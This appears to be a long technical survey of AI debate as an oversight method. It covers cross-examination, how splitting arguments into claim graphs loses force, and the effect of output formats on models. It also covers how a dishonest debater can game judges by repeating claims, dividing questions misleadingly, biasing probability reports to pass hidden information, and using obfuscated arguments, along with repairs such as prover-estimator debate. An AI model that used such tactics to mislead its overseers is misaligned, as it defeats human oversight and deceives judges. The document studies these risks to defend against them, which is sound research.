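Human debaters cannot consult earlier copies of themselves, so Barnes and colleagues designed two substitutes. In the first, a debater who gets an unexpected answer can take the debate back to the round that the question was about. The opponent confirms an answer, and they replay the debate from there. If a debate ends without backtracking, each side could predict the other's answers, which has much the same effect as if both had committed to their answers in advance. A losing debater could backtrack forever, so the method depends on debaters acting in good faith.

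The other substitute uses teams of two. One member of each team leaves the room while the other two debate and write notes, hidden from the judge, about what they mean. If A suspects that B has changed the meaning of an earlier statement, A asks a question about it. B answers, and so does B's partner, who comes back and reads the debate and notes only up to that statement. A's partner then reads the whole debate and guesses which answer is B's. If the guess is correct, A's team wins, because B's answer should show signs of having adapted to the later debate.

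Barnes and colleagues had not tested the team version when they described it, and a reader pointed out a serious problem in a comment. A blind guess is right half the time, so any team that expects to lose should make an accusation, even if it suspects nothing.

The evidence for cross-examination is also thin. Barnes and colleagues wrote that it seemed to help in practice and looked promising in several examples, but they gave no accuracy figures for debates with and without it. They also worried that in training, a debater would have an incentive to be unpredictable to its opponent, which is a copy of the same model, while staying consistent with its own earlier copies. They compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, in which teammates must choose the same move but cannot coordinate secretly. They thought the game had no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies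 that neither side would want to abandon, so training might produce strange or unstable behaviour.

With language models, developers can question real copies of a debater. But honest models are not perfectly consistent either, as the changeable AI judges in Prasad and Nguyen's debates suggest. Suppose an honest debater gives a misleading answer 5 per cent of the time through careless wording. If the opponent asks ten independent copies, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one will give such an answer, and the rules allow the opponent to show the judge only that one. Showing the judge all ten answers would make an honest slip easier to recognise, but would take more of the judge's time.

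## Arguments that lose force when cut into claims

An argument can lose force in a graph even if every word keeps its meaning. A judge who reads claims in separate nodes may assess each one alone, but some arguments only work when the judge considers their parts together. For example, many weak reasons may add up to a strong case, a conclusion may be the best available explanation of the evidence, or a fact may support one side in one account of events and be irrelevant in another.

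### Many weak reasons

In a cumulative argument, reasons that prove little individually make a strong case together. In 1971 the philosopher Carl Wellman described a closely related kind of reasoning, which he called conductive, and Trudy Govier later developed the idea. Each reason in a conductive argument separately supports the conclusion, and the arguer weighs them all against the reasons on the other side. Losing one reason weakens the case but doesn't destroy it, unlike in a proof, which fails if any step is wrong.

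Suppose debater B claims that the April flood damaged the footbridge's piers, and the judge starts with odds of 1 to 100. B lists ten small clues, among them a leaning handrail, a gate that no longer shuts and a puddle at one end of the deck. Each clue is twice as likely if the piers are damaged as if they are sound, so each doubles the odds. If the clues are independent, the judge can multiply:

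1/100 × 2¹⁰ = 1,024/100 ≈ 10.

The odds are now about 10 to 1 that the piers are damaged, a probability of 91 per cent.

A judge who asks whether each clue proves the damage will reach the opposite verdict. The leaning handrail alone raises the probability only from about 1 to about 2 per cent, so it doesn't prove the damage. The same is true of each of the other nine clues, so the judge rejects all ten and B has no evidence left. The judge is right that no clue proves the damage by itself, but should have asked how much each one shifts the odds.

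The US Supreme Court found a mistake of this kind in *United States v. Arvizu* (2002). A border patrol agent had stopped a minivan because of several small signs and found marijuana inside. An appeals court went through ten factors in turn and gave seven of them little or no weight. The Supreme Court rejected this "divide-and-conquer analysis", because facts that each have an innocent explanation can together justify suspicion. The agent needed only reasonable suspicion to make the stop, which is much less than proof.

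Multiplying is right only if the clues are independent, meaning that once the judge knows the state of the piers, learning one clue doesn't change the probability of the others. B's clues may not be independent, because a slight settling of the river bank could by itself tilt the handrail, jam the gate and cause the puddle. The table shows how much the relation between the ten clues matters.

| Relation between the clues | Odds multiplied by | Final probability (%) |
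|---|---|---|
| All independent | 1,024 | 91 |
| The first doubles the odds, each later one multiplies them by 1.4 | 41 | 29 |
| Five pairs, with the second clue in each pair repeating the first | 32 | 24 |
| All ten repeat one fact | 2 | 2 |

A judge who works with the logarithm of the odds can combine independent clues by adding their values. This is the easy case for the summaries that Irving and colleagues proposed. Addition fails when the clues are not independent, because the value of each then depends on which others the judge already has. Clues can also be worth more together than apart, as when a boot print proves little until someone finds the boot that made it.

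A cumulative argument is easy to draw. *An Approach to Characterize Graded Entailment of Arguments through a Label-based Framework* (2019) defines an accrual as the union of several arguments for the same conclusion, with that conclusion as their shared root. It is harder to decide how much the accrual is worth, because reasons can be weaker together than apart, as Henry Prakken, who studies formal argumentation, pointed out. Heat and rain may each be a reason not to go jogging, but a runner might welcome rain on a hot day. Prakken therefore treats the combination as a separate argument that replaces its parts.

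Dung's basic rule cannot represent such combinations, because one undefeated attacker defeats an argument as fully as ten would. *On the Graded Acceptability of Arguments in Abstract and Instantiated Argumentation* (2018) shows that a version of the theory that counts attackers can include a simple form of accrual. But counting gives strong and weak reasons the same weight, and it counts ten versions of the same fact ten times.

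Weights on the links would help if they measure the right thing. If a scorer rates each clue at 0.02 because it leaves the claim only 2 per cent likely, DF-QuAD raises the top claim from 0.01 to just 0.19. Labels such as "doubles the odds" would preserve the argument, but the judge would have to assess ten of them and check 45 pairs of clues for overlap. The graph could instead group the handrail, gate and puddle in one node as joint signs of a tilt. If that node counts as a single clue, eight clues remain and the probability falls to 72 per cent. The grouped graph is easy to read, but whoever draws it has to notice the overlap.

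A Bayesian network can represent the dependence exactly. If every clue depends only on the piers, the network needs 21 probabilities, one for the damage and two for each clue. If any combination of clues might matter, it needs 2,047. A judge with some training could read the smaller network, but nobody could check the larger one by reading it.

### The best explanation

An abductive argument concludes that something is true because it would explain the evidence better than the alternatives. Suppose B argues that the deck sags at its north end because the flood washed out the riverbed under a pier. A replies that a delivery van hit that end of the deck in May. B's argument is now much weaker because the sag has another possible cause, even though A has not denied that the deck sags or that a washed-out riverbed would make it sag.

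A's reply attacks the step from the evidence to the conclusion, which philosophers call undercutting. This makes it hard to place in a graph whose links run only between claims. *The Warrant Gap* (2026), a work on automated fact-checking, uses a separate label for passages that support a claim locally but lose their force because of missing context or omitted alternatives. OpenAI's 2019 rules also let a debater object to the way claims fit together.

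A better graph would have a node for each explanation and link every piece of evidence to all the explanations it bears on. It would no longer be a claim tree, because one observation would bear on several claims. Three explanations and five observations could have fifteen links, and the judge would have to compare the explanations instead of following one branch. A table with a column for each explanation would probably be easier to read.

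Neither a table nor a graph can include an explanation that nobody has thought of. The strength of an abductive argument depends partly on how hard someone looked for alternatives, so B should also have to list the other causes it considered. A language model may not notice if B leaves this out. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which language models struggled with abductive reasoning when checking claims.

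### Evidence that depends on the whole account

In a holistic argument, the weight of each piece of evidence depends on the account it belongs to. Suppose the engineer's report does not mention the piers. The omission suggests that the engineer found nothing wrong with them if the town asked for an inspection of the whole bridge, but it is no evidence of their condition if the town asked only about the steel. The node "the report does not mention the piers" is the same in both cases, so no fixed score could be right for both.

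The psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie proposed that jurors reason in this way. In their story model, jurors arrange the evidence into a story, consider how much of the evidence it covers and how coherent it is, and choose the verdict that fits it best. In a 1988 experiment, they gave mock jurors the same evidence from a murder trial in different orders. When the prosecution's evidence followed the order of events and the defence's was presented witness by witness, 78 per cent voted to convict. When they swapped the two arrangements, only 31 per cent did.

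The experiment shows that stories sway jurors, but it doesn't show that they lead jurors to the truth. A list of claims would reduce the advantage of the side with the better story, which is a point in favour of graphs. Legal scholars have long argued about whether courts should judge evidence item by item or as a whole. Those who favour judging it item by item want each inference stated explicitly so that someone can challenge it. Their opponents reply that the weight of an item depends on the rest of the case. Both sides are partly right, because errors are easier to find in a single item, while its weight is easier to judge in context.

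Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, show that checking events one at a time can miss false causal links between them. They split 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes into events and had GPT-4o mini retell each summary's events in a different order. Every event in the new version was true, but the order implied false causes. In one example, a man is violent towards a woman, they break up and she later goes out with someone else. The reordered version puts the outing first, so it seems to have provoked the violence.

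When GPT-4o mini compared the whole summary with the source, it scored a true summary above a false one 64.2 per cent of the time, where guessing gives 50 per cent. A method that used the same model to check one fact at a time reached 50.5 per cent, no better than guessing. Methods that checked whole sentences reached between 51.6 and 56.6 per cent. Reading the whole text was clearly better, though still unreliable, and newer models might do better with either approach.

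Zheng and colleagues then built a method that checks the order of events as well as the facts, and it beat the other methods that check small units by more than 8 points. So a graph can represent this kind of meaning if somebody realises beforehand that order matters and includes it in the graph.

Floris Bex, a researcher in law and artificial intelligence, has proposed a more general way to combine stories with arguments. The story is a chain of events linked by cause and effect, and arguments based on the evidence support or attack each event and each causal link. For the footbridge, the chain would run from the flood to the washed-out riverbed, the sinking pier and the sagging deck. A judge could see immediately that no evidence supports the second event. But the judge has to keep two kinds of link apart, because "causes" and "is evidence for" often run in opposite directions. The judge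 still has to decide whether the story as a whole is plausible.

### Judging one step at a time

A commenter on the essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* distinguishes two versions of the hypothesis that people can settle a large question in small parts. In the strong version, a person can divide any question into easier ones and combine the answers. In the weak version, there is a tree of questions in which a person can check every step, assuming that the answers below it are correct. Debate needs only the weak version, because the debaters find the tree.

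An argument from ten independent clues can be split into steps that a judge checks separately. Each step can state the odds so far and add one clue, so the judge never has to consider all ten together. Dependent clues are harder, because the judge at the tenth step may need to know about the previous nine. A holistic argument may have no smaller steps that a judge could check separately. The essay relies on a different assumption, that every bad argument has some explanation of why it is bad, and this explanation doesn't have to identify one faulty step.

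Ought tested step-by-step judging with people in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). An expert, meaning someone who had read the whole text, took a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90 per cent likely to be true or at least 90 per cent likely to be false. The expert then built a claim tree, with subclaims supporting the main claim and quotations from the review supporting each subclaim. A second expert added quotations to undermine each step.

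Each participant judged a step without seeing the review or the rest of the tree. Some read the main claim and its subclaims and estimated how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others read one subclaim and the quotations for and against it. Ought combined at least four estimates for each step and accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

Ought collected 2,722 judgements on trees of three depths. At depth zero, participants saw only the main claim. At depth one, quotations supported it directly. At depth two, subclaims connected the quotations to the main claim, with an average of 4.2 steps to judge. The table shows the results for the settings that accepted the most true claims while keeping at least 80 per cent of accepted claims true.

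| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55 |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65 |
| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69 |

Rejecting every claim would have been right 51 per cent of the time, so the single steps did help. They helped mainly against false claims, and even at depth two the method rejected more than half of the true ones. Ought could not say whether depth two was better than depth one. The results also depended heavily on how Ought combined participants' estimates, which varied widely for the same step. With the median estimate and a pass mark of 75 per cent, accuracy at depth two was only 55 per cent.

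Ought examined the errors under one fixed setting, where the method accepted 9 false claims and rejected 12 true ones. In 8 of the 9 false claims, judges had failed to notice that important evidence was missing, and 8 had steps that were too complex. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims covered the film's politics and the reviewer's excitement at its spread, but the reviewer was excited by the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could not point this out, because rebuttals had to be quotations and no quotation stated what was missing.

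Another false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called them "kids" and "brats", but meant that they were immature adults. Scattered remarks in the review made this clear, including one that a member of the group had finished college. But quotations were limited to 200 characters, and none that short corrected the impression. In some cases 300 characters would have been enough, while in others the relevant context was spread across a review of perhaps 5,000.

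Indirect evidence contributed to 6 of the 12 wrongly rejected claims. One review describes a woman called Ruth who deals with an old racist at work, gets stuck behind a truck belching smoke and has the plot of her new book spoiled by a stranger in a bar. No single sentence gives much indication of the film's quality, but the paragraph as a whole is warm. This is the clearest evidence in the experiment that a holistic argument can lose force when it is divided into claims. But mistakes by the experts who wrote the claims and trees contributed to 8 of the 12 errors, so the division into steps was not the only cause.

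Ought expected larger trees to handle such cases better, but requiring every step to pass makes a larger tree more likely to fail even when it is sound. If a sound step passes 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a sound tree of four steps passes 66 per cent of the time and one of twenty steps passes 12 per cent of the time.

Ought listed many limitations of its experiment. The experts worked for Ought, knew its aims and chose claims that suited trees of depth two. Ought selected the settings after seeing the data, changed the instructions during the experiment and let some participants judge several steps of one tree. Judges of the main claim at depth two could also read more text than those at depth one. Ought also didn't compare the judges' verdicts with those of people who had read a whole tree, so the experiment can't show how much dividing the argument reduced accuracy.

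### Later tests with language models

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) come closer to measuring that loss in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*. They had an early Claude model answer 1,200 multiple-choice questions in several ways. It was right 86.0 per cent of the time with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, 85.6 per cent when it had to write its reasoning as subquestions and answers in one context, and 81.8 per cent when it answered each subquestion in a separate context, without seeing the original question.

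So the explicit structure barely reduced accuracy, and most of the loss came with the isolation. But isolation also made the model less vulnerable to misleading hints in the question, which lowered accuracy by 16.0 points when the model wrote its subquestions in one context and by only 3.6 when it answered them separately. A judge who sees only one step is neither misled nor helped by the rest of the argument. *Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) describes a compromise in which a model judges each step separately but also reads the steps before it.

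Fact-checkers face a similar problem when they split a long claim into parts. Akhter and colleagues divided 399 complicated rumours from Twitter into 1,169 subclaims. They scored a model's verdicts with macro-F1, the measure Elasky and colleagues also used.

| What the model read | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Whole claim and all the evidence | 0.564 |
| Subclaims with correct labels, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.587 |
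| Subclaims with correct labels, each with its own evidence | 0.627 |
| Subclaims without labels, each with its own evidence | 0.549 |

Only the third row is a significant improvement on the first, and it relied on people to label which subclaims were true. When the same model predicted the labels, the score was 0.596 if each subclaim had its own evidence and 0.434 if the same evidence was repeated for every subclaim. On another collection, which had neither human labels nor separate evidence for each subclaim, splitting the claims lowered the score from 0.755 to 0.688. A debate judge doesn't start with correct labels, so these results give little reason to expect that splitting an argument will by itself improve the verdict.

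*SoK* (2026), a review of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the research it covers that guarantees a claim's truth is preserved when the claim is split into parts. Even a split that preserves the truth may lose what the claim implied. The damage to plain factual text can be small. *VetScore* (2026) checked 120 passages of veterinary advice that a model had split into claims and found problems in 11, including five slight changes of meaning. Correcting the splits changed the scores only a little.

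A model judge may not need much context either. According to *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a language model checking another model's output gets almost all the benefit of a source from the tenth or so nearest the claims in question. That is encouraging for graphs that quote a sentence or two around each claim. Such a short quotation would not have been enough to judge the claim about high-school activists, because the evidence against it was spread across the review.

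*The Warrant Gap* offers a partial solution. Its method splits a claim into parts to find relevant passages, then scores those passages against the full claim. A debate judge could likewise inspect the nodes one at a time but decide how much each one matters in the context of the whole argument.

### What limits cost the debaters

A length limit can force debaters to cut part of an argument before any judge reads it. If OpenAI's 2019 rules had allowed ten claims, their 250-character limit would have left B at most 25 characters for each clue. A's hedge about the water level, "as far as anyone reported", takes up exactly 25. Debaters short of space will probably drop such qualifications first. The honest side needs them more because it has to avoid claiming too much.

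Longer limits reduce this problem but don't remove it. Letting debaters build a case over several turns, as they could at New York University, has the same effect.

A required format might also make a language model reason less well. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), an early study of this, tested simple formats with one field for reasoning and another for the answer, and found that strict requirements lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks. The results of later experiments are more complicated.

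*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested ten models on mathematics, science and logic, asking for answers in formats such as JSON, which stores text in labelled fields. When models were only instructed to use the format, the six open-weight models lost between 1 and 7 percentage points on average, while three of the four closed models, all recent, lost nothing. Most of the loss came from the instruction itself, and software that blocks any output outside the format added little to it.

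The losses were concentrated where the format most changed the length of the model's answer. Of the formatted answers, 71 per cent were shorter than the free ones. This fits the worry about character limits, though Lee and colleagues did not test such limits directly. Letting a model answer freely and then convert its answer to the required format significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in 2.

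Fan (2026) argues in *Capacity, Not Format* that the loss depends on how close a model is to the limit of its ability. The table shows accuracy on hard mathematics problems. The detailed prose instructions required the same analysis as the JSON form.

| Model | Step by step (%) | Detailed prose (%) | JSON form (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
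| GPT-4o mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

Haiku 4.5 was also among the models that showed no loss in the experiments by Lee and colleagues. Fan's problems were harder, and Fan's form had separate fields for the known values, the approach and a check of each step, whereas Lee's had little more than reasoning and an answer. In Fan's experiments, Haiku often ran out of space before it finished, which explains much of its drop, but GPT-4o mini's loss remained when Fan gave it four times the space. When Haiku reasoned in prose first and then filled in the form, its accuracy rose from 54.3 to 82.0 per cent.

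The strongest model Fan tested, Claude Opus 4.7, fell from 96.2 to 91.0 per cent on competition mathematics, a net loss of seven problems out of 133. Fan also cites a study by Yuan and colleagues that found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. Researchers also disagree about where accuracy is lost. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points across three models, while enforcing the format lowered accuracy by 25.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B and only 1.2 for Qwen3-8B.

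Debate is meant for capable systems, which can usually reason before they write, so a simple format may do them little harm on questions within their ability. *Prove What You Can* (2026) supports this. Its format for logic problems starts each part with a field for free-text reasoning, and accuracy was about the same as or slightly higher than with ordinary step-by-step answers. But debates about the hardest questions would push even strong models towards their limits, where Fan found the losses.

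A debater also has to write well, and reasoning beforehand may not be enough to ensure that. When Lee and colleagues asked five models to write in LaTeX, a typesetting language, their writing scored about 5 to 16 points lower. Removing the LaTeX commands before judging made little difference, so the prose itself seems to have been worse. Hidden reasoning did not eliminate the loss. Writing the text freely and converting it to LaTeX afterwards reduced the loss to between 0.5 and 7 points.

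Formats may also narrow what debaters think of. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment with one-word tasks such as "Name a tree", to which the models already answered "oak" 94 per cent of the time. Asking for the word in a data format made the answers even more uniform. The average effect was small, and only six models changed significantly when considered individually, but those six included the ones with the most distinctive answers. These tasks are very different from arguing a case, but if the effect extends to arguments, a debater writing in a strict format would be less likely to find the unusual objection that exposes a common mistake.

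## How a debater can exploit explicit structure

Dividing an argument into claims can hurt an honest debater even when nobody intends it, and a dishonest debater can also exploit the rules. OpenAI's debaters did so by dividing questions misleadingly and by building arguments whose flaws nobody could find. Most of the other weaknesses are predicted from the rules rather than observed. The systems that compute verdicts have mostly run without debaters who gain by winning, so they are poor evidence of what a determined debater would do.

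### Poor replies that count as good ones

A format that computes a verdict from links needs a rule for claims that nobody attacked, and the usual rule is to accept them. *GRASP* builds this rule into structural sufficiency, the idea behind its ranking formula. A claim is sufficient if every claim that attacks it is itself attacked, so a claim with no attackers is sufficient by default.

Under this definition, any attack on an attacker counts as a defence, however bad it is. In the footbridge debate, B's point about the April flood attacks the inspection, and A's reply about the water level attacks B's point. That makes the inspection sufficient, even though B then answered the reply. B's answer makes the point about the flood sufficient too, so the definition accepts both the inspection and the objection to it.

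Dung's basic rule avoids this result, because a rebuttal must itself be accepted before it can defend another argument. But a poor rebuttal is accepted if nobody answers it. Suppose A ends the debate by saying that the piers are made of granite, and marks this as an attack on B's point about the riverbed. The rebuttal is poor because granite piers also sink when the ground under them washes away. But if B has no turn left, A's claim is accepted, B's point is rejected and the inspection is accepted again. The result would be the same if A had cited a diver's report that the riverbed was intact, which would have answered B's point.

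Scoring each attack reduces the problem. In the earlier example of the *GRASP* formula, a rebuttal that scored 0.5 raised an argument's strength from 0.56 to 0.81, but one that scored 0.1 would raise it only to 0.61. Scoring works if the scorer can tell that granite is irrelevant. Misra and colleagues did not test whether a debater could get high scores for irrelevant attacks.

Competitive policy debate, a team event in American schools and universities, shows how people respond to a similar rule. Judges usually treat a "dropped" argument, one the other team didn't answer, as conceded. Because answering an argument often takes longer than stating it, teams have a reason to present as many as they can. In a practice known as spreading, some debaters speak at more than 300 words a minute, about twice the speed of conversation. A weak argument can then decide a round because the other team ran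 out of time to answer it.

Human judges have some defences against this. Many give a dropped argument only as much weight as its reasons deserve, and some tell debaters to slow down. A fixed formula has no such defence unless its designers build in a limit. OpenAI's 2019 rules, for example, allowed each debater only two to four claims at a time.

### Repeating a claim

A debater can also exploit a formula by repeating one point in different words. Suppose a claim has a starting score of 0.5, one attacking argument scored 0.8 and one supporting argument scored 0.3. Under the DF-QuAD formula, the claim's final score is 0.25, so the verdict is "false". The table shows what happens if the debater adds reworded versions of the supporting argument and the scorer gives each one 0.3.

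| Versions of the supporter | Combined support | Final score of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.59 |

The fifth version changes the verdict to "true", although the judge has learned nothing new. Further repetition brings the score closer to 0.6 but never above it, because the attacker still lowers it.

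The opponent can respond by rewording the attacker once, which raises the combined attack to 0.96 and brings the claim back down to 0.44. The first debater then needs ten versions of the supporter to win again. The side with the stronger argument needs fewer copies, but both sides have to keep copying. An honest debater who refuses to repeat itself can therefore lose.

The obvious repair is to merge duplicates, as ARGORA does by discarding arguments too similar in meaning to earlier ones. But a debater trained against such a filter could learn to reword duplicates so that they pass. "The engineer found no cracks" and "the March survey gave the steelwork a clean bill of health" make much the same point but share almost no words. A stricter filter would catch more of these but could also merge two separate clues, such as a leaning handrail and a leaning lamp post. The opponent could instead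 point out the duplicates and let the judge decide, though this would use some of the opponent's space.

A cap on the number of claims is simpler. With at most three supporters at 0.3 each, the claim in the example cannot rise above 0.43. However, a cap also limits an honest debater's case if it rests on ten weak but independent clues. Counting only the strongest supporter would remove the benefit of repetition, but a second independent witness would add nothing.

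The calculation shows that repetition would help a debater under this formula, but not that debaters have learned to use it. The closest experimental evidence comes from Hackenburg and colleagues' study of policy conversations, in which persuaders who made more claims changed people's minds more. Those conversations were in prose, and the claims were not necessarily repetitions.

### Choosing how to divide the question

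A dishonest debater can mislead a judge by supporting a conclusion with true claims and leaving out a problem. Suppose A says that a footbridge is safe because its deck, steel and railings are sound, but doesn't mention the piers, which are faulty. If all three claims are true, B can't dispute any of them. A rule that makes B choose one of A's claims for the next round then protects A, because B can't choose the piers.

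*Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano's later account of the OpenAI experiments, describes this as one of the problems that led them to change the rules. They added to every round the question of which answer is better, given everything the debaters have said in that round. B can choose this question for the next round and explain there why sound railings do not make a bridge safe. This lets an honest debater raise the omission, but the judge then has to consider the claims together, which the division was supposed to avoid.

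A dishonest debater can also exploit the choice of what to argue about next. If the rules pick a debater at random to choose, the dishonest one can return to the same question whenever its turn comes up, and the debate may never reach a point simple enough for the judge. To prevent this, Barnes and Christiano have both debaters say after each round whether they would give up a small part of their score to continue. If neither would, the debate ends. If one would, that debater chooses the next question, and if both would, the rules pick one of them at random. A debater that stalls this way loses a little of its score each time, although Barnes and Christiano give no example of a debater that tried it.

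Rules about stated probabilities can reward dishonesty as well. Suppose a claim has a 98 per cent chance of being true. The honest debater says 98 per cent and the dishonest one says 99.99. If the judge picks whoever gave the higher probability to the actual outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98 per cent of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore recommend a scoring rule based on how much evidence the result provides for one debater over the other. With natural logarithms, the dishonest debater gains about 0.02 points when the claim is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false. The honest debater is then ahead by about 0.09 points on average, which encourages honesty provided that training rewards the average score instead of the number of wins.

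Even if the verdict is right, a debater may have influenced the judge in other ways. Debater A could win an honest debate about the footbridge with true claims that also make the town's engineer look careless. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) analyse this problem mathematically in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. In the protocol they study, one debater reports a probability at each step, and the other can stop the debate and ask for a check if a report seems inaccurate. Because the check has to tolerate small errors, the first debater can shift every report slightly in one direction and gradually pass the judge information about an unrelated question.

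The amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, while the chance of winning hardly changes. Holland and colleagues propose checking consecutive reports for a persistent bias, which leaves less room for exploitation but gives the judge more work. They derived their result and did not observe any AI system exploiting the structure this way.

### Flaws that nobody can find

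None of these repairs deals with the problem that Barnes and Christiano considered most serious, the obfuscated argument. This is a long argument for a false conclusion in which neither debater can locate the faulty step, even though the honest debater knows that something is wrong.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. The question is whether it has any prime factors besides itself. The honest debater says yes, because a reliable test can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. The dishonest debater says no, picks a number X, and claims that there is no prime factor below X and no prime factor above X.

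At least one of those claims is false, but the honest debater cannot tell which. Reliably identifying a false one would amount to factoring the number, which is far harder than showing that it is not prime. The dishonest debater can keep halving the ranges. After twenty rounds there are about a million ranges, and at most two contain a factor. A judge who checks a few at random will almost certainly find nothing wrong.

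The earlier debate about counting primes worked because the honest debater knew the correct count for each half and could always point to the wrong count. Recursion shortens the search only if someone knows which branch to follow, and when neither debater does, each round is a guess.

The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about an honest argument, claiming that the proof behind the primality test contains a mistake but that it can't say where. The judge then sees two long arguments, each accused of containing an unspecified error. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, but so is nearly every step in the dishonest one. To tell them apart, the judge would have to check so many steps that both debaters might as well have written out their whole arguments.

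Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat debate, because a judge could learn that failing to find a mistake in a well-understood proof means more than failing to find a factor. They were more worried about their physics questions. As far as they could tell, they could build an obfuscated argument for every question they had been studying, including those about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string.

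The honest arguments looked much like the dishonest ones. Two honest arguments had around 30 claims each with less than half of the tree written out. The two sides' probabilities for the final claims differed by at most 4 percentage points. To favour the honest side, a judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure about a single step, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

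They also give a general recipe for such arguments. Suppose A wants to argue that the footbridge is safe when it is not. A picks a statement that has an even chance of being true and that neither debater can check, for instance that a hidden coin landed heads. A then claims that the coin landed heads, and that if it landed heads, the bridge is safe. In formal logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So if the coin landed heads, A's second claim is false, and if it landed tails, A's first claim is false. B knows that exactly one of the claims is false but can only guess which. A can defend both claims similarly, using further coins. After ten levels there are 1,024 claims, and exactly one is false.

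No judge would accept an argument about coins, so in a real debate the dishonest side would use statements that an honest debater might also make, such as intermediate facts about the forces on an iceberg. Each statement should be likely to be true if the false answer were right, and have about an even chance of being true if it were wrong. An experienced physicist may feel that such an argument is needlessly messy, but that feeling comes from having solved many problems and is hard to justify to a layperson.

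This limits what debate can achieve in theory. The proofs that debate can settle any problem in PSPACE or NEXP assume debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano conclude that with realistic debaters, a judge can trust only answers in a much smaller class, MA. Roughly, these are answers with a proof short enough to write out and check.

The evidence that this happens comes from human debates, which makes it stronger than a derivation. But Barnes and Christiano describe examples instead of counting cases, and they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) still treat the problem as one any debate protocol must solve. They point out that if a debater loses by failing to find a flaw in the opponent's argument, the dishonest side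 can force a draw with an obfuscated argument.

### Prover-estimator debate

One of Barnes and Christiano's rules already contained part of a solution. If an argument depends on two claims and the honest debater knows that one is false but not which, giving each a probability of 50 per cent leaves out the fact that they can't both be true. Under the rule, the debater can say that the first claim is 50 per cent likely to be true, and that if it is true, the second is certainly false.

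*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) bases its protocol on such estimates. One debater, the prover, argues for an answer, and the other, the estimator, only assigns probabilities. In the July 2026 version, the debate runs as follows.

1. The prover states its answer, and the estimator gives a probability that the main claim is true. The prover starts with a small reward that depends on how far the estimate favours its answer.
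2. The prover says whether the estimate is too high, too low or about right. It then divides the claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
4. The protocol works out what these probabilities imply for the claim above and compares the result with the earlier estimate. The prover gains points in proportion to any gap if it named the right direction, and loses as many if it named the wrong one. If it said "about right", it neither gains nor loses.
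5. The prover chooses one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for that subclaim.
6. In the final round a human judge rules on the remaining claim. The prover scores the gap between the ruling and the estimate in the same way.

The estimator's score is the negative of the prover's. The important change is that the prover now has to identify an error in the estimates. In earlier protocols, the honest side had to find the flaw in the argument.

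Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each subclaim a 90 per cent chance of being true while saying that exactly one is false, which is consistent with giving the main claim a probability of zero. If the prover picks a subclaim at random, says the estimate is too low and sends it to the judge, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten. Its average gain is zero, so obfuscation doesn't help a prover that can't find the flaw itself.

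An honest prover must also be able to beat a lying estimator. If the estimator gives a true claim a low probability, it must also give some of the subclaims low probabilities to stay consistent. The prover picks one of those subclaims and says that the estimate is too low. Eventually, either the estimator raises its estimate, contradicting its earlier one, or the judge rules that the subclaim is true. The points at stake grow every round, so the honest prover gains more at this stage than anything it lost before.

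### What stability excludes

This defence of the honest prover works only if the argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims cannot add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure stability with a number, ρ, which is smaller for more stable arguments. If each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of being wrong.

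Suppose a conclusion holds if most studies of a drug support it, and two thirds do. To overturn it, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong, so ρ is 4. A proof with ten steps that all have to be correct is more fragile. If each step has a one in ten chance of being wrong, and exactly one step is always wrong, then the conclusion is always wrong, so ρ is 10.

Under the protocol, a dishonest prover still cannot expect to gain from an unstable argument, but an honest prover who relies on one may lose even if the argument is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that we should be suspicious of any conclusion that depends very precisely on many imprecise human judgements. That seems reasonable for drug studies but less so for a mathematical proof, where every step matters and each may be quite certain. Buhl and colleagues say the protocol will not be very useful if too many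 important questions lack stable arguments.

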